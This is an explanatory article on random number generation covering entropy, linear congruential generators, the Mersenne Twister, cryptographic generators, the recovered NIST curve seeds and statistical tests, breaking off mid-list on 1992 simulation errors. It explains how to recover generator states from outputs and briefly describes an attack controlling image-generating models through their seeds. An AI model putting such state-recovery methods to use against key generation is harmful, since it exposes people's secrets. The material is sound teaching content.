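# Failures of random number generation in computers and language models

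## What does it mean for a number to be random, and why can a program not make one alone?

A random number generator is a device or program that produces numbers nobody can predict better than by chance. Physicists use such numbers to simulate particles, statisticians to draw samples, game studios and casinos to deal cards, and cryptographers to make the secret keys that protect messages and payments. Dice and coins are too slow for most of this work, so computers do nearly all of it. But engineers design computers to do the same thing every time they start from the same point. A computer can get around this by measuring a physical process, such as electrical noise, with a device called a hardware generator, or by running a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed formula that turns a starting value (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random.

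Both methods have a record of failures. Large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, fail in a newer way. When people ask them to pick a number, a password or the winner of a draw, the models return a few values far more often than the rest. Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what someone needed from the numbers, and "random" can refer to at least three different needs.

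### Evenly spread, independent, unpredictable

"Random" describes a way of producing numbers, and only by extension the numbers themselves. *Random to Whom?*, an episode of the programming podcast CoRecursive, uses a cartoon from the web comic xkcd to show why nobody can judge a single number random by looking at it. In the cartoon, a programmer has written a function for producing a random number that always returns 4, and explains in a comment that the 4 was chosen by a fair dice roll. The 4 may well have come from a fair roll, but everyone who uses the function afterwards gets the same number.

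*Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions* (Barker, Kelsey and colleagues, 2025), a standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an ideal source of random bits as one whose bits are unbiased, independent of each other, and unpredictable. Unbiased means that every allowed value has the same probability, which is called a uniform distribution. Independent means that earlier values do not change the probabilities of the next one. Unpredictable means that an opponent who knows how the source works and has watched its past output still cannot guess the next value better than chance. Unpredictability therefore depends on the opponent's knowledge and computing power as well as on the source.

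The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... is evenly spread, since half its digits are 0 and half are 1, but its digits are not independent. A 1 follows every 0, so anyone who has spotted the pattern can predict every later digit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* pairs this example with a subtler one, which Champernowne published in 1933. His sequence is the whole numbers written in binary, one after another, and it begins 0 1 10 11 100 101. In the long run, all blocks of a given length appear equally often, so a gambler gains no advantage by studying which digit tends to follow 0110. Yet anyone who knows the rule and the current position in the sequence can work out the next digit with certainty.

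A source can also look non-random and still be hard to predict. *Randomness Requirements for Security* (Eastlake, Schiller and Crocker, 2005), a guideline for internet engineers, gives the example of someone who rolls a die and stores each result as a text character. The eight-bit codes for the characters 1 to 6 all begin with the same five bits, so the stored data will fail simple statistical tests even though the next roll is as uncertain as ever.

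A bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives tosses that are independent but far from even. In *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*, first printed in 1951, the mathematician John von Neumann (1961) gave a way to correct the bias. You toss the coin twice. If the two tosses agree, you ignore them and start again; if they differ, you take the first as the result. Heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the result is exactly fair, though with this coin it takes about eleven tosses on average. The method relies on the tosses being independent. In the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, for example, every pair is 0, 1, so the result is always 0.

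### Measuring uncertainty and bias

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is to someone who knows how the source produced it. If outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have 3 bits. Min-entropy looks only at the likeliest outcome:

H_min = −log₂ (max p(x))

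It measures how hard the best single guess is. If a source has m bits of min-entropy, an opponent who makes that guess is right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. When all outcomes are equally likely the two measures agree. For the bent coin they do not:

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits per toss

H_min = −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits per toss

The gap matters when somebody is trying to guess. Suppose a person makes a passcode from ten tosses of this coin. A thief who tries ten heads gets in 35% of the time, because the ten tosses have only 1.5 bits of min-entropy. Their entropy is 4.7 bits, the same as an even draw from the 26 letters of the alphabet, which a thief would guess on the first try only 1 time in 26. Eastlake and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a faulty generator of 128-bit keys that produces the key zero half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among all the other keys. The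 entropy formula gives about 65 bits for such a key (their text has 64), but the min-entropy is 1 bit, because an attacker who tries only zero succeeds half the time. For this reason, security standards generally use min-entropy.

Entropy is a property of the source that produces the bits. Barker and colleagues compare it to a mean or a variance, which describes a probability distribution rather than any particular string drawn from it, although engineers often speak loosely of "a string with 128 bits of entropy". *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the example of a source that can send only two messages, which has at most 1 bit of entropy however long and complicated the messages are.

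A third measure compares a source with the distribution somebody wanted from it. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between the bent coin and a fair one is ½(|0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5|) = 0.4. This means 40% of the total probability would have to move from heads to tails to make the bent coin fair. The distance is 0 when two distributions match exactly and 1 when they have no outcome in common.

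A low distance can mislead, because people usually compute it from how often each single value appears. The alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... has a distance of 0 when measured this way. The distance rises to 0.5 when measured over pairs of neighbouring digits, since only two of the four possible pairs occur, and to 0.998 over blocks of ten digits.

### Why a program cannot add uncertainty

Von Neumann's paper is famous for the remark that a person who tries to make random digits by arithmetic "is, of course, in a state of sin". His reason was that a strict arithmetic procedure is not a method of producing random numbers.

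A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. Run it with no input and there is one possible output, with probability 1 and entropy 0, however messy that output may look. Give the program a seed, and all the uncertainty in the output comes from the seed. Each seed leads to exactly one output. Two seeds may lead to the same output, in which case their probabilities add up, but one seed can never split into two outputs. The likeliest output is therefore at least as likely as the likeliest seed, so the min-entropy cannot rise. The ordinary entropy cannot rise either, because merging outcomes only ever removes uncertainty. With S for the seed and f for the program,

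H(f(S)) ≤ H(S) and H_min(f(S)) ≤ H_min(S).

Eastlake and colleagues give the example of a program that makes 128-bit keys from an 8-bit seed. An attacker can find the key by running the same program on all 256 possible seeds, instead of searching all 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys (a 39-digit number).

Programs that read the clock or time the user's keystrokes behave differently on each run, but those readings are inputs and count as part of the seed. A program cannot create entropy alone, so its output has at most as much as the readings supply.

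A more serious objection is that pseudo-random generators work. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat this as one of three apparent paradoxes in information theory, since deterministic steps cannot meaningfully increase information, yet people use them to produce randomness every day. Finzi and colleagues argue that entropy, as the formulas define it, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, while real opponents have limits. *The Beautiful Deception* (2025) describes a generator with a 256-bit seed whose output can continue forever but holds only 256 bits of true information. An unlimited observer could find the seed by trying all 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, but a real computer could try only a tiny fraction of them. If the generator's formula also allows no shortcut, the generator is cryptographic, meaning that nobody without the seed can feasibly predict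 its next output from the earlier ones. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but cryptographers conjecture that they do and rely on them.

A program can hide how little uncertainty there is only as long as its internal numbers stay secret. Barker and colleagues compare a pseudo-random generator with dice. Seeing which faces of the dice are showing tells a player nothing about the next roll, but an opponent who learns the generator's state, meaning the numbers it keeps in memory between outputs, can compute everything it will produce until fresh entropy comes in from outside.

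### Random processes and random-looking sequences

People also call a sequence random because it has no visible pattern, whatever produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this randomness of the product and distinguishes it from randomness of the process. Either can occur without the other. A fair coin will almost certainly never land heads a thousand times in a row, but if it did, a random process would have produced an orderly sequence. A researcher who surveys the incomes of everyone whose minute of birth ends in 7 uses no random process, but gets a sample that is as good as random for the purpose, provided that birth minute is unrelated to income.

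Kolmogorov complexity measures the randomness of a sequence itself, whatever process produced it. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define it as the length of the shortest computer program that prints the sequence and then stops. Ten thousand 1s have a very short program, and so do the first ten thousand digits of π, even though they look irregular. A sequence counts as random when its shortest program is about as long as the sequence itself. Most sequences are random in this sense, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Finzi and colleagues write that 1001011100 is more random by this measure than 0101010101, although a fair coin produces either with the same probability. (For strings this short, the choice of programming language can matter more than the strings do, so the measure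 is more meaningful for long ones.) Complexity is also related to entropy, since a long run of tosses of the bent coin has a complexity of roughly 0.47 bits per toss. The output of a pseudo-random generator has low complexity even if it appears to have no pattern, because the formula and the seed together make a short program for it. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so it cannot serve as a practical test, but file compressors such as gzip give a rough upper estimate.

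### Which uses need which property

A simulation needs numbers that are evenly spread and independent. Predictability does no harm because no opponent is trying to guess the numbers, and von Neumann wanted it. He rejected feeding physical random digits straight into a computer solely because nobody could then repeat a suspect calculation with the same numbers. He wrote that anyone who considers arithmetical methods of producing random digits is in a state of sin, but he recommended such methods in the same paper. He suspected that a "cooking recipe", such as squaring a number and keeping the middle digits, would work as well as anything, provided somebody tested the results.

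A computer game that nobody plays for money only has to feel fair, but an online casino needs unpredictable cards, because a player who can work out the next one can take the casino's money. A fair draw, say for a lottery prize or a place at a school, needs an even spread, because each entrant has a claim to the same chance. It must also be unpredictable, since an organiser who can foresee the result can choose when to hold the draw to get the result they want.

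Secret keys and passwords must above all be unpredictable. Eastlake and colleagues write that a password needs only this property, so it is harmless if the first bit of every character is always 0. Keys have a fixed length, so their bits should also appear evenly spread and independent. A printed table of random digits would work well for a simulation but is a very weak source of keys, because an attacker can get the same table. Security requires surprisingly little real uncertainty. Eastlake and colleagues estimate that even a very secure system rarely needs a key of much more than 200 bits. A few hundred random bits a day, which a person could produce by tossing a coin, are enough if a cryptographic generator stretches them into as many keys as the system uses.

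## How do pseudo-random generators work, and how do they differ from true randomness?

A pseudo-random generator keeps a state in memory. For each output, it computes a new state from the old one and turns the new state into the output. The state has a fixed number of bits, so it can take only a finite number of values. Once a value recurs, the generator repeats the same sequence of states in a loop. The length of this loop is the generator's period. Physical noise has no such loop, and no one can compute the next measurement of it from the previous one.

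### Linear congruential generators

One of the simplest designs, the linear congruential generator, keeps a single number X as its state and updates it by the rule

X′ = (aX + c) mod m

where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. The multiplier a, the increment c and the modulus m stay fixed. Take a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and the seed 7. The first step gives 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 16. The next gives 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1. Carrying on like this produces

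6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7

and then 6 again. The loop contains all 16 possible values, so this generator has a full period. Other constants do worse. With a = 3 instead of 5, the same seed comes back after only eight steps. Hull and Dobell worked out in 1962 which constants give a full period, and Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, restate their conditions: c and m must have no common factor, a − 1 must be divisible by every prime factor of m, and if m is divisible by 4 then a − 1 must be too. The multiplier 5 passes because 5 − 1 = 4, while 3 fails because 3 − 1 = 2.

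Over a full period, the values are spread perfectly evenly, unlike typical random draws. Sixteen fair draws from 16 values would include every value exactly once only about 1 time in 880,000. Normally, some values would repeat and others would be missing. People who run simulations therefore try to use only a small part of a generator's period.

The order of the numbers is a bigger problem. In the toy sequence, even and odd numbers alternate, so the last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1. The last two binary digits repeat every four steps and the last three every eight, which is why each number differs by 8 from the number eight places later (6 and 14, 1 and 9, 8 and 0). A program that simulated coin tosses by checking whether each output was odd or even would alternate between heads and tails. The problem remains with a larger modulus. Whenever m is a power of 2 and the period is full,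 the k-th lowest bit repeats every 2ᵏ steps, so the lowest bit of even a 64-bit generator alternates. Many generators therefore keep the low bits in the state but leave them out of the output.

The interactive teaching page *Pseudorandom Number Explorer* (Pavlic, 2026) shows that larger generators of this type contain the same sort of pattern, usually packed too densely to notice. In the RANDU generator, the pattern becomes visible when the outputs are viewed in threes.

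Anyone who sees a few complete outputs can also work out the constants. Suppose an observer knows that m = 16 and sees 6, 1, 8. The differences between neighbours are −5 and 7. The increment c cancels out of these differences, so each one is a times the one before:

7 = a × (−5) mod 16

The only solution is a = 5. Then c = 1 − 5 × 6 = −29, which is 3 mod 16, and the observer can predict every later number. The observer can also run the generator backwards. Since 13 × 5 = 65 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16, multiplying by 13 undoes multiplying by 5, and the previous state is X = 13 × (X′ − 3) mod 16. For X′ = 6, this gives 13 × 3 = 39, which is 7 mod 16, the seed.

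### The Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister has a far larger state, made up of 624 numbers of 32 bits each, which programmers call words. Python's standard random module uses it, and *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026), a paper on attacks that exploit the randomness in machine learning, lists it among the most common pseudo-random generators. Each new word depends on just three earlier ones, the words 624, 623 and 227 places back. Its arithmetic relies on XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. To make a new word, the generator

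1. joins the top bit of the word 624 places back to the lower 31 bits of the word 623 places back;
2. shifts the result one place to the right and, if the bit that drops off is a 1, XORs it with a fixed constant;
3. XORs that with the word 227 places back.

The lower 31 bits of the oldest word play no part in this, so the working state has 624 × 32 − 31 = 19,937 bits. If all of them were 0, they would stay 0 forever. The generator passes through every other state before repeating, so its period is 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1, a number with 6,002 digits. A few of those states are bad, such as those where almost every bit is 0, from which the output takes a long time to look random again. *Exploring Xoshiro's Close-Repeats Flaw*, a critique of a related generator, describes the usual defence of such designs as "too big to fail": there are so many states that a program is extremely unlikely to land on a bad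 one by accident.

The output is predictable despite the long period. Before the generator outputs a word, it applies four reversible mixing steps, called tempering, which improve the spread of the bits. The last step takes a word y and XORs it with a copy of itself shifted 18 places to the right. The shifted copy has zeros in its top 18 places, so the top 18 bits of y stay the same. The lower 14 bits are XORed with the top 14, which an observer can read in the output, so XORing them with those bits again restores them. The other three steps can be reversed in a similar way. An observer can therefore recover one word of the state from each full 32-bit output, and 624 consecutive outputs give the whole state, which determines every later output. If a program reveals only part of each output, the observer needs more outputs, but each revealed bit is still an XOR of state bits at known positions,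 so the observer can look for the state by solving a large set of linear equations.

This predictability does not matter for a physics simulation, but it mattered a great deal for the cryptocurrency wallets whose makers used the Mersenne Twister to create secret keys. Games fall in between. Factorio, a game about building factories, uses a pseudo-random generator to decide whether a new item is of higher quality. In *Reversing Factorio's RNG*, Gegell (2026) explains how a copy of that generator, running from the same state, can predict which items will improve. Gegell then built a working predictor out of the game's own machinery. The predictor stopped working when a later version of the game changed how it uses the generator, although the generator itself stayed the same.

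Neural networks can learn to predict some of these generators from their output. Tao and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on linear congruential sequences. With a fixed modulus, the networks learned to continue sequences whose multipliers and increments were not in the training data. This worked for moduli up to 2³², and the number of earlier outputs needed grew only as roughly the fourth root of the modulus. The networks used the weakness of the low bits. They looked back by the largest power of 2 available, copied the low bits from there, and then worked out the higher ones. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) extended the work to permuted congruential generators, which scramble the state with shifts and rotations before releasing part of it. The networks handled moduli up to 2²² and needed a number of earlier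 outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus to predict the next with 90% accuracy. In a related test, a network predicted the 256th bit correctly 95% of the time from a plain congruential generator that had a 16-bit state and released only its top bit. These generators are very small compared with the default in NumPy, a popular numerical library for Python, which is a permuted generator with 128 bits of state. If the same trend continued, a network would need about 2⁶³ outputs (nine billion billion) to predict it. For the Mersenne Twister, a network adds nothing useful because, according to *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026), the function it learns matches the generator's own algebra and is no faster to use.

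### What makes a generator cryptographic

The generators so far are predictable because their equations are easy to solve. A cryptographic generator needs equations that nobody can solve in any feasible time. Two definitions from 1982 make this precise. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali used the next-bit test. Give a program the first i bits of the output, and ask it for bit i + 1. The generator passes if no efficient program P does noticeably better than a coin toss at any position:

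Pr[P(b₁ … bᵢ) = bᵢ₊₁] ≤ ½ + ε

Here a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length k, and ε must be negligible, meaning that as k grows, ε shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of k.

The toy generator's lowest bit alternates, so that bit is easy to predict. The Mersenne Twister's next output can't be predicted from only its first few outputs, but it can be predicted after 624.

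Andrew Yao worked with computational indistinguishability. A program D receives a string that is either the generator's output G(s), from a random seed s, or a truly random string r of the same length, and answers 1 if it takes the string for the generator's. The generator passes if, for every efficient D,

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(r) = 1]| ≤ ε

Finzi and colleagues note that Yao proved the two requirements equivalent, even though this one lets D look for any pattern, not just a way to guess the next bit.

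A program that can predict some bit of the generator's output can also tell that output from truly random strings by checking whether its prediction is right, since on truly random strings it would be right only half the time. For the other direction, suppose D tells the generator's output from truly random strings with an advantage of 0.1, and the strings are 1,000 bits long. Replacing the generator's bits with truly random ones, one at a time from the end, turns the first kind of string into the second in 1,000 steps, so at least one step must shift D's answers by at least 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001. The strings before and after that step differ only in whether one particular bit came from the generator or from a fair coin. D's answers therefore carry some information about the generator's bit, and one can turn D into a program that predicts that bit slightly better than chance. An advantage of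 0.0001 is small but not negligible in the sense above, so the generator would also fail the next-bit test.

Indistinguishability also explains why pseudo-random numbers can replace true ones in ordinary programs. Finzi and colleagues use the example of quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices to avoid slow cases. If quicksort ran much more slowly with the generator's numbers than with truly random ones, anybody could tell the two apart by timing it. Similarly, if a cryptographic generator caused any efficient simulation to give noticeably wrong answers, that simulation could be used to distinguish the generator's numbers from truly random ones.

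### Running a cipher on a counter

Designers usually build such a generator from a cipher. A cipher such as AES takes a secret key K and a block of 128 bits and turns the block into another that looks unrelated to it. To make random numbers, a program uses the seed as the key and encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on:

output = E(K, 1), E(K, 2), E(K, 3), …

The counter is predictable, so all the uncertainty comes from the key. Anyone who could predict the next block from the earlier ones would have found a weakness in the cipher, which cryptographers have tried to break for decades. A program can also jump ahead, because computing the millionth block takes only one encryption.

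AES output does have a small statistical flaw. Under one key, AES turns different inputs into different outputs, so no block ever repeats, whereas truly random 128-bit blocks would start to repeat after about 2⁶⁴ blocks. The toy generator's output was too even in the same way, but with AES the flaw appears only at a scale that no ordinary program reaches, and changing the key long before then avoids it.

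The computer scientist Sebastiano Vigna designs fast generators that are not cryptographic. In *A PRNG Shootout*, he still recommends using a stream cipher, such as ChaCha20 or AES in counter mode, and considering the fast generators only when that is impossible. The programming language Rust uses a stream cipher by default, but the JavaScript engines in Chrome, Firefox and Safari use xorshift128+, one of Vigna's generators, which is unsuitable for generating secrets.

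A cipher protects the output only while the key stays secret. An attacker who copies the state of a plain counter generator, perhaps by reading the computer's memory, has the key and the counter and can compute every block it has produced or will produce. To protect earlier outputs, the generator can use part of its own output as a new key after each request and erase the old key. An attacker who then copied the state would have to break the cipher to recover the old key from the new one.

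Protecting later outputs requires fresh entropy from outside, added in large enough batches. If the computer adds 8 unpredictable bits at a time and releases some output after each addition, an attacker who knows the old state can try all 256 possibilities and keep the one that matches the output. After sixteen additions, the computer has used 128 bits of entropy, but the attacker has needed at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts. If the computer instead saves up the same 128 bits and adds them at once, the attacker faces 2¹²⁸ possibilities and can no longer track the state.

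### Why nobody has proved that these generators are secure

A proof that some generator meets Blum, Micali and Yao's definitions would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. The two are equal if every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

A generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. It is easy to check whether a particular seed produces a given string by running the generator. If P equalled NP, an efficient program could also determine whether any such seed exists. It would identify every string from the generator and misidentify at most one in 2¹²⁸ truly random strings, so it would tell them apart almost perfectly. The same argument works for seeds of any length, so cryptographic generators can exist only if P differs from NP.

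The question was still open in early December 2026. Even a proof that P differs from NP would probably not show that safe generators exist. It would show that some problems have hard cases, but a generator is safe only if nearly every seed is hard to find. For now, people trust AES and ChaCha20 because many capable people have tried to break them and failed.

### The seeds of the NIST elliptic curves

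In October 2026, an old linear congruential generator turned out to be the source of some of the most widely used constants in cryptography. The constants belong to ECDSA, a method of signing messages and web certificates digitally, whose security rests on the mathematics of elliptic curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of curves for it in 2000. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, gives their equation as

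y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

with different values of b and p for each curve. As far as anyone knows, nearly every b is safe, but somebody who secretly knew of weak curves could have picked one on purpose.

As a safeguard, the standard gives a 160-bit value for each curve, also called a seed, and derives b from its hash. A hash function scrambles its input so that nobody can steer the result. This prevented anyone from choosing b directly, but whoever chose the seeds could have tried many and kept one that led to a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explanation. Suspicion persisted, partly because the agency had planted a backdoor in Dual_EC, a random number standard.

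The best available account of where the seeds came from is that of Jerry Solinas, a long-serving NSA employee. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes the recollection that the seeds were hashes of a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither Solinas nor Bob Reiter, who wrote the code, could remember the exact words. Amateur searchers tried many phrases without success. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty of $12,288 for the answer, to be tripled if the winner gave it to charity.

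A team at the AI company Anthropic claimed it on 15 October 2026, after an internal version of its model Claude had found the answer. Owen (2026) summarises the search in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Claude set the joke aside and guessed that the NSA's program had used a standard random number function from a 1990s C library, a collection of ready-made routines for programs in the C language. It wrote a scanner to check whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of such a function. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit word began with a 0. A single 160-bit seed has five words, so it would show this by chance 1 time in 32, and Anthropic put the probability of the whole pattern at 1 in 5,810. A function called lrand48 would produce this pattern because it returns only 31 bits, which leaves the top bit of each 32-bit word as 0.

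Behind lrand48 is a linear congruential generator with a 48-bit state:

X′ = (25,214,903,917 X + 11) mod 2⁴⁸

The seeds of the five main curves (P-192, P-224, P-256, P-384 and P-521) revealed less of the state, because the program had taken only one byte (8 bits) from each step, leaving the other 40 bits unknown. But each state follows from the previous one by the same formula, so the missing bits depend on one another. The possible runs of states form a regular grid in many dimensions, called a lattice, and the true run is the grid point close to the values given by the known bytes. A standard method called LLL can find such points quickly. A match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because there are only 2⁴⁸ possible states but 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds, so a randomly chosen seed would fit some run of this generator with a probability of at most 2⁻¹¹².

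Once Claude had a state, it could run the generator backwards, as in the toy example. The function that starts this generator, srand48, puts its 32-bit starting value in the top bits of the state and a fixed pattern in the lowest 16. Those 16 bits repeat every 65,536 steps, so only one state in 65,536 could have been the start. For all ten seeds recovered this way (the five from NIST and five from an earlier banking standard), a possible starting state contained a clock reading between May 1997 and April 1998, stored as the number of seconds since the start of 1970.

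Valsorda (2026) confirmed the answer in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by independently rewriting the procedure in the programming language Go. The procedure starts the generator from the clock time, takes 20 bytes as a candidate, tests whether they lead to a valid curve, and takes the next 20 if they don't. For P-256, the program started at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was its 1,842nd candidate. P-224 took 7,026 candidates.

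Valsorda's article names the library function as drand48, while Anthropic's, according to Owen's summary, names it as lrand48. Both functions use the same formula, 48-bit state and seeding function. They differ only in that drand48 returns a fraction between 0 and 1 and lrand48 returns a whole number. A program that needs the top eight bits of the state gets the same byte from either, so the disagreement does not affect the explanation.

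No one has yet explained why about half the candidates that met the known rules never appeared in the standard. The run for P-256, for example, had already reached an acceptable seed at candidate 876. Valsorda suggests that a bug in the original software may have rejected good curves half the time, but has found no explanation that fits well.

None of this revealed a weakness in the curves. If the NSA had made secret keys this way, an attacker could have found them quickly by trying every second of 1997 and 1998. But the seeds were public from the start, and the keys that people use with the curves do not come from them. The predictability was reassuring because it limited how many seeds anyone could have tried in search of a weak curve. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶. Even if the NSA had been free to pick any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates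 after each, it would have had about 2³⁰ options, or "barely 30 bits of freedom" in Valsorda's words. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weak curve required 70 bits. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, reports that the winners gave the prize, now $36,864, to the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit organisation that provides free web certificates.

### Pseudo-random, cryptographic and physical sources compared

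| | Ordinary pseudo-random generator | Cryptographic generator | Physical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Exact, from the same seed | Exact, from the same seed | None, unless somebody records the output |
| Speed | Under a nanosecond per number for the fastest | Fast, especially on processors with built-in support for the cipher | Usually much slower |
| Predictability | Easy to predict after enough outputs | Infeasible without the seed, if the cipher is sound | Depends on the physics and on the device working properly |
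| Typical failure | Patterns in the output, or an opponent who recovers the state | A guessable seed or a leaked state | Bias, drift or a broken part |

Programs do not use physical noise for everything mainly because it is slower. *One RNG to Rule Them All* describes relying on physical sources alone as unrealistic for most applications, because they produce too few numbers and need further processing. Speed matters less than it used to when choosing between the two kinds of formula. Vigna advises programmers to check that a cipher's slowness has a real effect on their program before they reject the cipher. A stream cipher also works in blocks, so it uses more memory and takes longer to produce some numbers than others. This uneven timing can be a problem in systems that must respond within a fixed time.

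*DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack on image-generating models in which the attacker controls the picture by controlling the seed. It recommends replacing the pseudo-random generator with a device that measures quantum events. No algorithm could predict the output of a properly built device, however much computing power the attacker had, so its security would hold even if someone proved that P equals NP. Without a seed, however, the user could not make the same picture twice.

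The three also differ in how easy their failures are to notice. A physical source that has jammed or become badly biased is often easy to spot, because its bits stop looking random. The patterns in a weak formula may take millions of numbers to appear, but they are the same on every run, so other people can confirm them. A cryptographic generator with a bad seed is the hardest to detect, because each sequence it produces can look perfectly random even if an attacker could guess the seed in a few hundred tries.

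## Can statistical tests show that a generator is good enough?

People usually check a generator by running statistical tests on its output. Each test computes a single number from the output, called a statistic, such as the share of 1s. The tester then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that a truly random source would give a value at least as extreme as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, often 1%, the tester rejects the generator.

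Suppose a generator produces 100 digits with these counts:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 9 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 19 | 10 | 8 |

An even source would average 10 of each. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences from 10 and divides by 10:

χ² = (1 + 16 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 9 + 1 + 81 + 0 + 4) / 10 = 12

A truly random source gives 12 or more about 21% of the time, so the test does not reject this generator, despite its 19 sevens. Because nobody had singled out 7 before seeing the data, the relevant probability is that any digit appears 19 or more times, which happens in 4 or 5% of random samples. For 7 alone, it happens in only about 1 in 200. More data would settle whether the generator is biased. If 1,000 digits came out in the same proportions, χ² would be 120, and the chance of a random source giving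 a value at least that high is below one in a billion billion.

A very low χ² is also suspicious. Repeating the digits 0 to 9 in order ten times gives χ² = 0, but a random source would split 100 draws this evenly only about once in 42 million attempts. Like the total variation distance for single values, χ² ignores order, so a tester also needs other statistics, such as χ² for pairs of neighbouring digits.

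Test suites therefore combine many statistics. The best-known official one, NIST's SP 800-22, has 15 tests for streams of bits, which measure, among other things, the share of 1s, the lengths of runs of identical bits, and how well the stream compresses. TestU01, by Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard, includes a long battery called BigCrush, which Vigna uses to compare generators. PractRand, by Chris Doty-Humphrey, tests longer and longer stretches of output, up to terabytes. Even a perfect source fails a test with a 1% threshold about once in a hundred tries, so NIST's suite counts passes over many streams. A perfect source should pass on about 990 of 1,000 streams, and the suite requires at least 980, roughly three standard deviations lower.

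### RANDU

IBM's RANDU, a linear congruential generator that many scientists used in the 1960s and 1970s, shows how much depends on the choice of statistic. Its rule is

x(n+1) = 65,539 x(n) mod 2³¹

with an odd seed. IBM chose the multiplier because 65,539 = 2¹⁶ + 3, which made the arithmetic fast. Two steps multiply x by the square of that number:

(2¹⁶ + 3)² = 2³² + 6 × 2¹⁶ + 9 = 2³² + 6 × (2¹⁶ + 3) − 9

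The term 2³² is a multiple of 2³¹, so it disappears, leaving

x(n+2) = 6x(n+1) − 9x(n) mod 2³¹

Starting from 1, for example, RANDU gives 65,539 and then 6 × 65,539 − 9 = 393,225.

Programs usually divide each output by 2³¹ to get a fraction u between 0 and 1. For any three fractions in a row, the relation above means that

9u(n) − 6u(n+1) + u(n+2)

is a whole number. The expression must be more than −6 and less than 10, so only the 15 whole numbers from −5 to 9 are possible. Each of them defines a plane. If a program uses three successive outputs as the coordinates of a point in a cube, every point lies on one of 15 parallel planes, with empty gaps about 0.09 wide between them. Single outputs and pairs are spread much better, so a test that looks only at those can miss the defect. R Project's *Random Numbers from Congruential Generator RANDU* describes a sample of 400 such triples, taken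 from a Fortran system on VAX computers, in which the planes are plain to see.

All generators of this type have the problem to some degree. In *Random Numbers Fall Mainly in the Planes* (1968), Marsaglia proved that with modulus m, all points made from n successive outputs lie on at most (n! m)^(1/n) parallel planes, whatever the multiplier. With RANDU's modulus, the limit for triples is 2,344 planes. Marsaglia compared the points to "the atoms in a perfect crystal at absolute zero" and worried that twenty years of simulations might contain unrecognised errors.

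### The 1992 simulation errors

RANDU fails a simple test on triples, but in 1992 physicists found generators that had passed the usual tests and still gave wrong answers. Alan Ferrenberg was preparing to simulate the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbours. According to Science News' *The Bias of Random-Number Generators*, he first tried his program on the two-dimensional version, whose exact solution is known, and got the wrong result. A different generator with well-known defects gave a result much closer to the exact solution.

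Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong published the finding in *Monte Carlo simulations* (1992). They tested five generators on a grid of 16 × 16 magnets:

- CONG, a linear congruential generator with multiplier 16,807 and modulus 2³¹ − 1;
- R250, which XORs the outputs 103 and 250 places back;
- R1279, which does the same with the outputs 1,063 and 1,279 places back;
- SWC, which subtracts one earlier output from another and carries a digit over to the next step;
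- SWCW, which combines SWC with a simple arithmetic sequence.

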